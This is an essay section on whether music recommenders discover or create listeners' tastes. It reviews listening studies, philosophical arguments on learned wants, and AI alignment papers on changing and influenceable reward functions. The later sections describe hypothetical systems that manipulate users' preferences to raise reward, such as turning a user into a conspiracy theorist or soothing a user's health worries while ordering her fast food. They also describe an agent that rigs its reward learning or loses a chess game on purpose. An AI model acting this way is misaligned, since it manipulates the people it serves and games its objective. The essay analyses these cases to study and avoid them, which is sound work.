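Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, recruited Spotify users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study had four short sessions over six weeks and paid participants £1 for each. At least 338 people finished the first two sessions, and 251 finished all four.

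In the first session, each person chose one of 13 genres to explore. As a nudge, the list put the genres furthest from the person's usual listening at the top. Classical was the most popular choice. Participants then received a playlist in their genre and agreed to listen to it for a week. The system picked the tracks by a weighted score:

score = w × match with the listener's own taste + (1 − w) × how typical the track is of the genre

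Liang and Willemsen randomly gave some people a personalized playlist (w = 0.8) and others a more typical one (w = 0.2). From the second session on, people could change w with a slider. Those who had started with the typical playlist set w slightly lower at first, but the difference soon faded. Interest in the playlists also fell. In the first week, 86% said they had played the playlist more than once, compared with 55% for the third playlist.

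To see whether tastes had changed, Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks at the start with those six weeks later. They measured how far these tracks were from the chosen genre in energy, danceability, acousticness and how positive the music sounded. On average the distance shrank by 0.034, on a scale where most distances were below 1. The change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but every participant used the tool, so they can't tell whether the tool caused it. The distance can also shrink when someone hasn't listened to the chosen genre at all. For example, a listener who switched from loud rock to quiet folk would move closer to classical music on this measure.

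The random assignment gives better evidence. Profiles moved further among people who had started with the typical playlist, so the playlists probably affected what people played. But participants saved these playlists to their Spotify accounts, and the assigned listening may have counted towards their most-played tracks. Profiles moved less among people who used Spotify every day, which Liang and Willemsen attribute to the other music those people play. If that explanation is right, the changes in profiles may mainly reflect the listening people had agreed to do.

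### A month of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, avoided this problem by keeping their music off Spotify. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music, and analysed the 94 who took part regularly. For the first four weeks, participants listened to music as usual. For the next four they also heard a three-minute mix every weekday, and for the last four they heard no mixes. One group's mixes covered a different kind of electronic music each day, including ambient, techno and drum and bass, while the other group heard only trance.

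The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to hear an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each yes earned a point. The median score was 4 out of 5 at the start, which left little room to rise, and 4 at the end. The share of people scoring at least 3 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group.

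The statistical evidence for those increases is weak. Across both groups, a rise in openness like the one just after the month of listening would occur by chance about 10% of the time. For the rise that remained four weeks later, the figure is 16%. (A preprint, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), gave 5% for the first of these, before the researchers corrected for the number of tests.) Porcaro and colleagues conclude that exposure makes people more open to a genre and that the effect fades quickly, but their data are also consistent with no effect.

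In a timed test, people's automatic associations with electronic music moved the other way, from slightly positive to neutral. The mere exposure effect predicts that they would become more positive. However, people had to sort genre names such as "vaporwave" and "downtempo" in the test, and the daily sessions didn't include genre labels, so they had little chance to connect the names with the music.

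Variety made no detectable difference to openness or to these associations, but it did affect what people believed about electronic music. At the end of the study, the varied group's agreement that electronic music has many styles averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in the trance group. Both groups remembered starting near 3.

Variety also made people more curious. After each mix, they could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. But the varied group didn't like its music more than the trance group did, and may have liked it slightly less. Some people in the varied group opened playlists even after mixes that most of the group disliked. If a service counted only those clicks, the varied music would appear to suit people better.

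### Coming back to a song

Playing a song again weeks later, unprompted, is better evidence of liking it than a click is. Manolovitz and Ogihara (2020), in *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery*, tested whether recommending a song repeatedly makes such replays more likely. Nineteen Spotify users each gave the researchers the 30 songs in their latest Discover Weekly playlist before listening to it. The researchers arranged each person's songs into six weekly playlists of ten, with ten songs appearing once, ten twice and ten three times. They chose which songs to repeat by a rule that balanced liked and disliked ones, since people might otherwise have returned to the repeated songs only because those were better.

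A month after the last playlist, 18 of the participants reported which songs they had since chosen to play. They had chosen more of the songs they had heard two or three times than of those they had heard once. The third hearing added no clear benefit.

Ratings changed less. Of the 379 songs that people rated more than once, 263 kept their first rating, 73 went up and 43 went down. Songs first rated neutral changed more often, with 43 of 116 ending as liked and 20 as disliked. This mix of rises and falls is consistent with people discovering their tastes, but shifting moods could also produce it on a scale with only three options.

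Repetition may have worked mostly by reminding people of music they already liked, without making them like it more. People were much less likely to forget a song they had heard more than once, even among songs they had liked from the start. Returns to a song also rose clearly with repetition if people had liked it on first hearing, but not if they had been neutral about it.

Another explanation is the timing of the playlists. Every repeated song appeared in week five or six, while the songs people heard only once had all appeared by week four, so the repeated songs were fresher in people's minds when the study ended. This could also explain why three hearings did no better than two, since both sets had been played equally recently. A better schedule would play every song for the last time in the same week.

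### Gradual routes into a genre

Ruth's service could start her with jazz that sounds like soul or go straight to bebop. Moscati and colleagues studied a year of listening records from 4,070 users of the streaming service Deezer to see which way listeners go in ordinary use. They grouped tracks into 128 clusters by which ones people put in the same playlists. A cluster counted as new to a listener if she had played nothing from it for at least the first six months of her records.

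The first track people played from a new cluster tended to be one of its more popular and less typical ones. Over the next nine tracks, they moved towards music that was less popular and more typical. Ruth, for example, might start with a famous jazz ballad and work towards the records that jazz fans play.

These trends were weak, with correlations of −0.11 for popularity and −0.15 for distance from the middle of the cluster. Moscati and colleagues also left out any track a person played only once that year, so their records omit much of the music people tried and dropped. They did not separate tracks listeners picked from tracks Deezer played for them, so the trends could partly reflect Deezer's choices.

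*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. Each participant named 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to get to know, then rated six batches of 20 songs within two weeks. Six people heard the new genre from the first batch onward. Eight moved towards it gradually, along chains of songs in which each song resembled the next. Another seven moved gradually too, but the system used their likes and dislikes to choose among the chains.

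The system began by treating each chain as if it had already received one like and one dislike, which gave it an estimated 50% chance of success. If Ruth liked a song from one chain, that chain's estimate rose to two likes out of three, or 67%. Other chains got a fraction of a like, depending on how similar their songs were. A chain whose song had a similarity of 0.5 got half a like, which raised its estimate to 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%. The system then picked chains partly at random, favouring those with high estimates while still trying some that had received little feedback.

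By the end, the people who had moved gradually rated their affinity for the new genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who had jumped. They also liked 34% of the songs they heard from that genre, compared with 12%. The group whose feedback guided the system did slightly better than the other gradual group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap between jumping and moving gradually is large, and random assignment makes it more credible. But the groups also heard different music. The people who jumped got 120 songs from an unfamiliar genre in two weeks, and their affinity started higher than the other groups' and then fell. They may have tired of the genre from hearing so much of it. The gradual groups heard fewer songs from the genre, and those songs may have been closer to what they already liked. So the gradual route could have formed a taste,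 helped people find the part of the genre that suited them, or kept them from tiring of it. Nonnemaker and colleagues didn't check whether the difference lasted beyond the two weeks.

### The best sign of a lasting taste

These studies used several measures of taste, and each can rise for other reasons.

| Measure | Where it appears | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Genre profile | Liang and Willemsen | Assigned listening, or similar-sounding music from other genres |
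| Stated openness or affinity | Porcaro and colleagues; Nonnemaker and colleagues | A wish to please the researchers |
| Song ratings | Manolovitz and Ogihara; Nonnemaker and colleagues | A better choice of songs |
| Voluntary return | Manolovitz and Ogihara | Better memory of the song |

Voluntary return is probably the best of these measures. It takes some of the listener's own time, and after a month's gap, passing boredom or enthusiasm should have worn off. But returning to a song is not the same as liking it. Manolovitz and Ogihara describe an experiment by Morgan Ward and colleagues in which people choosing between a familiar and an unfamiliar song tended to pick the familiar one, regardless of how much they had said they liked each. Ruth might go back to a jazz track because she knows it, without having acquired a taste for jazz.

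It would be a stronger sign if, months after the researchers stopped sending her jazz, she sought out jazz they had never played her and said she enjoyed it. None of these studies measured that. Liang and Willemsen could have come close by leaving the study's tracks out of people's profiles and checking again later in the year. Even this would show only that the taste had lasted, not whether people had discovered it or formed it.

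A streaming service could count such returns for millions of people if it stopped recommending jazz to them in the meantime, but it would have to wait a long time. Knight argues that people come to appreciate a genre over years, and the longest of the studies that sent people music lasted twelve weeks.

### Volunteers, dropouts and missing groups

The people in these studies mostly wanted to explore. Liang and Willemsen told participants to pick a genre they were curious about, and Nonnemaker and colleagues also let participants choose what to explore. Someone who picks jazz may already suspect that she would like it, which makes discovery more likely than if a platform had picked the genre for her. Porcaro and colleagues chose the genre themselves and found no clear rise in openness. Even their volunteers were unusually willing, and the researchers suspect that people who dislike electronic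 music wouldn't sign up for a month of it, even for pay.

Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to find. At the end of the electronic music study, people rated their appreciation of the genre at 3.7 out of 5 and recalled it as 3.1 before the study. They gave both ratings on the same day, after twelve weeks of questions about the genre, so some may have remembered their earlier appreciation as lower than it was.

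Dropout can make tastes appear to change when they haven't. Suppose five listeners rate jazz at 2 and five rate it at 6, for an average of 4. If three of the low raters leave, the average rises to about 4.9 although nobody has changed their mind. Liang and Willemsen avoided this error for the Spotify profiles by comparing each person's later profile with their earlier one. But the people who stay may still be atypical, and Liang and Willemsen didn't invite some of the least engaged users back for the last two sessions. Nine of the 30 people who began Nonnemaker and colleagues' study never finished, which matters a good deal with such small groups.

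None of the studies that sent people music had a group that learned about the genre without hearing it. By the end of the electronic music study, people believed the genre was more varied than they had thought, but a short article might have taught them the same thing. Porcaro and colleagues could have added one group that read about a different style each day and another that did nothing. They would have needed many more people, because they had planned for about 50 in each group, which is enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not a small one.

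## Philosophical and formal arguments about which changes in taste count as service

Suppose a larger study without these gaps showed that Ruth had no taste for jazz until her streaming service gave her one. She enjoys jazz now, and the service plays her plenty of it. We still wouldn't know whether the service had done her any good. Economists had much the same dispute about advertising more than sixty years ago.

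### Creating a want and then satisfying it

In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers can't justify their work by the wants it satisfies if the same work creates those wants. He imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Anyone who finds him a shirt does him a favour, however odd the want. But if the man bred the demons himself, and his efforts to calm them only stir them up, having fewer demons might help him more than getting more shirts.

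So Galbraith objected to counting it as a gain when a producer satisfies a want that the producer created, not to strange or frivolous wants themselves. If Ruth lacked nothing in the first week, and in the fourth she wants jazz and gets it, she may be no better off. He added that a want can't be very urgent if advertising can create it, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He seems right about urgency, but many things that aren't urgent are still good.

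In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed with John Kenneth Galbraith that people wouldn't want most things if nobody produced them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought people learn to want everything except food, shelter and sex by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody needed novels before they were written. Hayek wasn't born with his taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. If Galbraith's argument were sound, literature would have little value too.

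Galbraith and Hayek can both be right. Hayek showed that having learned a taste from others doesn't count against it, but not that every learned taste is a benefit. Galbraith's argument fits a want that mainly makes people feel worse without the thing wanted. If Ruth used to be content on evenings without jazz but is now restless, and jazz only makes her as content as she was before, the service has done nothing for her. But if her evenings without jazz are as good as ever and her evenings with it are better, she has gained something she never asked for. A service could look into this by asking how she feels on days with and without jazz.

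Hayek also argued that no single producer can decide what a particular person will want, because she sees competing offers and follows the example of other people. If a producer could do this, he conceded, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity". A recommender comes closer to doing this than an advertiser did in 1961, because it picks songs for one listener at a time and adjusts to her response. It also has some control over whose example she follows, since collaborative filtering determines whose habits affect her feed. Still, there is little evidence that a service can pick a taste in advance and reliably produce it in real people. ProRL did something similar only with simulated users, and a month of electronic music barely changed the listeners in the study by Porcaro and colleagues.

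### Approval before, approval after, and an acceptable history

If a learned taste can be worth having, something other than the change in taste must separate a good music teacher from a company that hooks people on whatever it sells. One candidate is whether the person approved the change beforehand. If the service asks Ruth on the first day whether she would like to spend a month learning to enjoy jazz, and she says yes, it is at least doing what she agreed to.

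If she says no, the conclusion is less clear. She is judging jazz before she can hear what its fans hear, and a rule that always respected her answer would also forbid a friend from dragging her to a concert she ends up loving. It also matters what she agreed to, because agreeing to hear some jazz doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let a company change her taste.

If a change in taste counts as service when the person approves of it afterwards, the friend with the concert tickets can count as serving someone's taste. After the month, Ruth says she is glad of her new taste. But the same month may have produced both the taste and the point of view from which she judges it.

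Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all such changes are good for people, and that 90% of people approve after a good one. If only 30% approve after a bad one, Ruth's approval raises the chance that her change was good from 50% to 75%. If 90% also approve after a bad one, the chance stays at 50%. Ruth might have been just as grateful for country music if the service had spent the month playing her that instead.

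Regret afterwards is better evidence than approval, since a process that makes people like something would normally make them less likely to regret it. Her approval is also stronger evidence when it rests on things that the month of jazz probably did not change, such as whether she still gets enough sleep.

A third possible test is whether Ruth would accept how her taste developed if she found out. Suppose the service shows her its records. They might show that it detected her replaying soul tracks with jazz chords and offered her more of them. Or they might show that it bought an exclusive jazz catalogue, overplayed soul until she tired of it, and then added jazz late at night, when she rarely skips anything. She might enjoy jazz equally in both cases but resent only the second.

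This works better than asking whether she approves of the result, because loving jazz gives her little reason to excuse trickery. But she may forgive a good deal out of gratitude. The service could get a more independent answer by describing its method to listeners who hadn't been through it. Even then, the history mainly shows whether the company treated her properly. Ruth could decide that it had wronged her and still reasonably go on enjoying jazz.

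### Setting out to love music

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) judges how a person came to value something by distinguishing changes people make in themselves from changes that happen to them. Following Joseph Raz, she asks whether the person is responding to what they see as reasons. A man who gives up meat because he thinks eating it is wrong has changed himself, but if he gives it up because the shops have none, the change has happened to him.

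Callard distinguishes two ways people can change themselves, self-cultivation and aspiration. Her example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism because she wanted to be a good guest when her relatives in Hungary cooked for her. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain. Her example of aspiration is Bill, who has never liked classical music but decides to open himself up to it. He takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a symphony subscription. He doesn't expect the music to relieve his stress or impress anyone. If he said he was doing it for music's intrinsic value, the words would sound hollow, because he can't yet appreciate that value.

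Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls the kind of reason Bill has "proleptic." It describes someone who knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) illustrates the idea with two students from Callard's later book. Both want a good grade in a music class, but only one would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. The other may still have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony.

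Callard uses aspiration to explain what college teachers do. They help students with a change that the students are trying to make, whereas a shop just supplies what its customers already want, and parents decide what is good for their small children. This defends Hayek's schools better than the fact that people learn most of their tastes, because although a teacher creates the want that she satisfies, she does so as part of the student's own project.

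Recommenders can be sorted similarly. An ordinary one treats Ruth as a shopper who already has her tastes. One like ProRL treats her more like a child, although a parent is supposed to have the child's good in mind, while the platform has a catalogue to promote. A service could instead ask Ruth whether she wants to learn to hear what jazz fans hear and, if she does, explain how a solo works and offer harder records as she improves.

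Ruth didn't set out to learn anything, though. Jazz turned up in her feed, so by Callard's test the change began as something that happened to her. Later she started looking up jazz herself. If she did so because she had begun to hear something worth understanding, the rest of the change may have been her own work. Callard admits that some cases are hard to classify, such as a person who takes up exercise under pressure from friends.

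Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and testing himself. As he got fitter, running hurt less and he noticed more to enjoy, until he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed. He also points out that people rarely understand their goals completely, whatever they are doing. These are good objections to Callard's theory of reasons, but they barely weaken her distinction between changing oneself and being changed, because Katsafanas agrees that people sometimes try to acquire new values.

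Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whom Callard is answering, raised a different objection. She argued that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child or emigrate, because the choice will change the person's core preferences, and any answer arbitrarily favours the person before or after the change. But a month of jazz will leave most of what Ruth cares about unchanged, so she has some stable basis for deciding.

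Aspiration is probably too strict a criterion of service, because few people set out to acquire their taste in music. The criterion is also incomplete, because Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. Someone could work just as hard to acquire a taste that does him no good, and a company could encourage him to try.

### Being oneself in a recommended feed

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2025) asks whether recommenders help people to be their authentic selves. He discusses two parts of authenticity. The first is acting on desires that you endorse on reflection. Here Brown uses the account of Harry Frankfurt, who called desires about what to want "second-order desires". The second is understanding yourself well enough to know what your second-order desires are, or to form good ones.

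Brown thinks current recommenders do badly on the first part because they rely on behaviour. If he stops at a video for twelve seconds, he may want more like it, he may hate it or think it a waste of time, or his wife may have started talking to him.

Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone screen time that they could not easily override. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% of participants set binding ones and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that people use their phones differently from how they would choose to in advance.

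Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who began to question her sexuality because Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She then realized for herself that she was bisexual.

A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Because of where she lives, the system keeps showing her posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She mistakenly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. In *Taste and the algorithm*, Emanuele Arielli (2018) worries that platforms sort people into ready-made categories and steer them towards content to increase consumption, even though they can look like tools for introspection.

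The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms answer questions about our own minds at all, because their predictions rest on what similar people have done, while he thinks it is up to each person what she believes and wants. Brown replies that this objection applies only to people who defer to the algorithm without reflection, which House didn't do. The reply seems right but incomplete, because a suggestion about someone's tastes can change those tastes. If a service tells Ruth that she behaves like a jazz fan, she may start to become one.

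On Brown's view, a taste can be authentic even if exposure formed it, because people partly create themselves. His example is a lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks about her career. But exposure might also form the second-order desire. If the service gave Ruth both her liking for jazz and her wish to be a person who likes jazz, the agreement between them would be as weak a sign as her approval afterwards.

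Brown wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their choices. He sees that these aims can conflict with self-discovery, because House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. He proposes that the service mention the resemblance it has found and ask whether the user wants more. Ruth's service could tell her that people who play her favourite soul records often like a certain kind of jazz, and let her decide. That would also give her part of the history she needs to accept or reject it. But Brown notes that engineers still struggle to explain complex recommenders, and that many users ignore the controls they already have.

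### A model in which preferences can change

Computer scientists face the same problem when they decide what score a system should maximize. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step, the system takes an action, which earns a reward and may change the state of the world. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. A single reward function determines the reward for each action.

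Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a reward function for each "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her judgement. The system's actions can move her from one state to another. She may therefore value the same action differently depending on her state, and someone has to choose which of her judgements counts.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates each showing at −100 and doing nothing at 10. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further showings at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

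Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time. The first showing costs 100 and each later one earns 100:

total after n showings = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives a total of 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing. After three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and after ten they are 800 and 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into one. Recommenders that plan ahead to collect clicks work roughly like this, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. The sum also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which is hard to justify.

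Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result for people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person can average more reward after the change than before it, a system that scores by current preferences will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Ruth's switch from soul at 6 points to jazz at 9 follows the same logic.

If the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, ten showings total −1,000 and doing nothing totals 100, so it leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies. If he returns to his natural state and wants them to stop, it will change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. If Ruth's service had fixed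 its record of her tastes after years of feeding her pop, it would hold her to pop in the same way.

A system that follows someone's initial preferences can even change him against his later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him.

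### Eight objectives and one set of numbers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table restates them for Ruth.

| Objective | What the system tries to maximize | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value by her taste at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Value by her taste at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Value by her taste at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes unwanted change |
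| Natural shifts | Value by the tastes she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those tastes, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Value by her current taste, without altering how her tastes would naturally develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Value of the next step alone | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
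| Privileged | Value by one taste that the designers consider correct | Someone has to pick that taste |
| Unambiguous benefit | Only policies that no possible taste of hers rates below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards resembles the final objective and has the same flaw. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant finds that she ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health and orders her fast food. She is content with this outcome, but would have been horrified by it when she made the request.

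The last objective in the table is their own proposal. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better by one of Ruth's tastes without becoming worse by another. Suppose a month with some jazz and a month without the service both score 5 by her starting taste, but score 9 and 3 by her later taste. The jazz passes on those two tastes. If it scored 4 by her starting taste, it would fail, however much she came to love it. The rule also counts every taste that the service could have given her, so the jazz could fail because of a love of country music that she never acquires.

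Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The model also leaves out preferences about change itself. Bob can rate conspiracy videos, but he can't directly say how he feels about becoming a person who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences, which would bring the model closer to approval beforehand and to Brown's second-order desires.

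Their most general argument uses a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An automated personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. Once she is exercising, she has more energy and rates further nudges at 100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, however, so any objective based only on the numbers must treat them alike.

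One could reply that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could write every relevant fact into the model. Somebody would also have to decide which facts are relevant. The same numbers could describe Ruth's move to jazz or a move to videos that she can't stop watching, and her ratings alone wouldn't show which one the service had caused.

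### Learning that the learner cannot influence

Another approach is to require that a system only ever learn what people want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while it is already trying to maximize it. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter:

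P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The sum covers every possible world. The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees, and so how likely each world seems, but not which reward function goes with each world.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child can only find out what they both think, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, and a child who wants points will ask the mother.

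Armstrong and colleagues call a process like the second one riggable, because the agent can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

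The definition sharply separates discovery from formation. Suppose the service assigns a 50% chance to Ruth having an undiscovered taste for jazz. Playing her jazz moves that estimate towards 100% if she has the taste and towards 0% if she doesn't, but the expected estimate stays at 50% whatever the service plays. Suppose instead that exposure forms the taste, and she has an 80% chance of liking jazz after a month of it but only a 10% chance otherwise. The service can then raise the chance from 10% to 80% by playing jazz, which makes learning her taste riggable, like the child's choice of parent. If jazz listeners earn the service more points, it has an incentive to play her jazz.

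If a service's estimates of its listeners' tastes were accurate to begin with, it could check whether it was creating a taste for jazz by randomly varying how much jazz it played them, since only creating a taste should raise the average estimate.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For Ruth, this could mean using as the target the taste she would have had under some fixed policy, whatever the service actually does. That removes the reward for steering her taste, but somebody still has to choose the policy. It could be no service, a random feed or a month of jazz, and each would give a different target. The definition of uninfluenceable also stops the service only from influencing the target, not from changing Ruth. A system that always used her initial taste would satisfy the definition, but it could still lock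 her in or treat her as the other system treated Derek.

### Newer proposals

Recent work has turned to which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while a system is learning from them. Some shifts reflect better-formed preferences, and the system should follow them. It might do better to ignore others, such as a change that comes from no longer weighing all the information. The right technical response depends on the cause: giving different weights to different judgements may suit a legitimate change, and methods that resist noise suit random variation. The system therefore needs information about why the person changed, which Ruth's listening history doesn't provide.

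*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that matching a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments, because AI systems help form the preferences they are meant to follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personal assistants that target a user's current preferences. It cites Kanwal and Tran, who redefine the task as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

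This describes Ruth's situation better than the idea that her service simply finds and satisfies her tastes. But a regulator of her tastes would need a standard for good influence, and people who disagree about Bob and Diana would disagree about that standard too. A company might also take the new task as permission to decide what she should like. A cautious service could at least ask her before it tries to change her taste, tell her how it is doing so, and stop if she objects. It would then rely on several imperfect signs instead of one, and Ruth would have some say while the taste was still forming.
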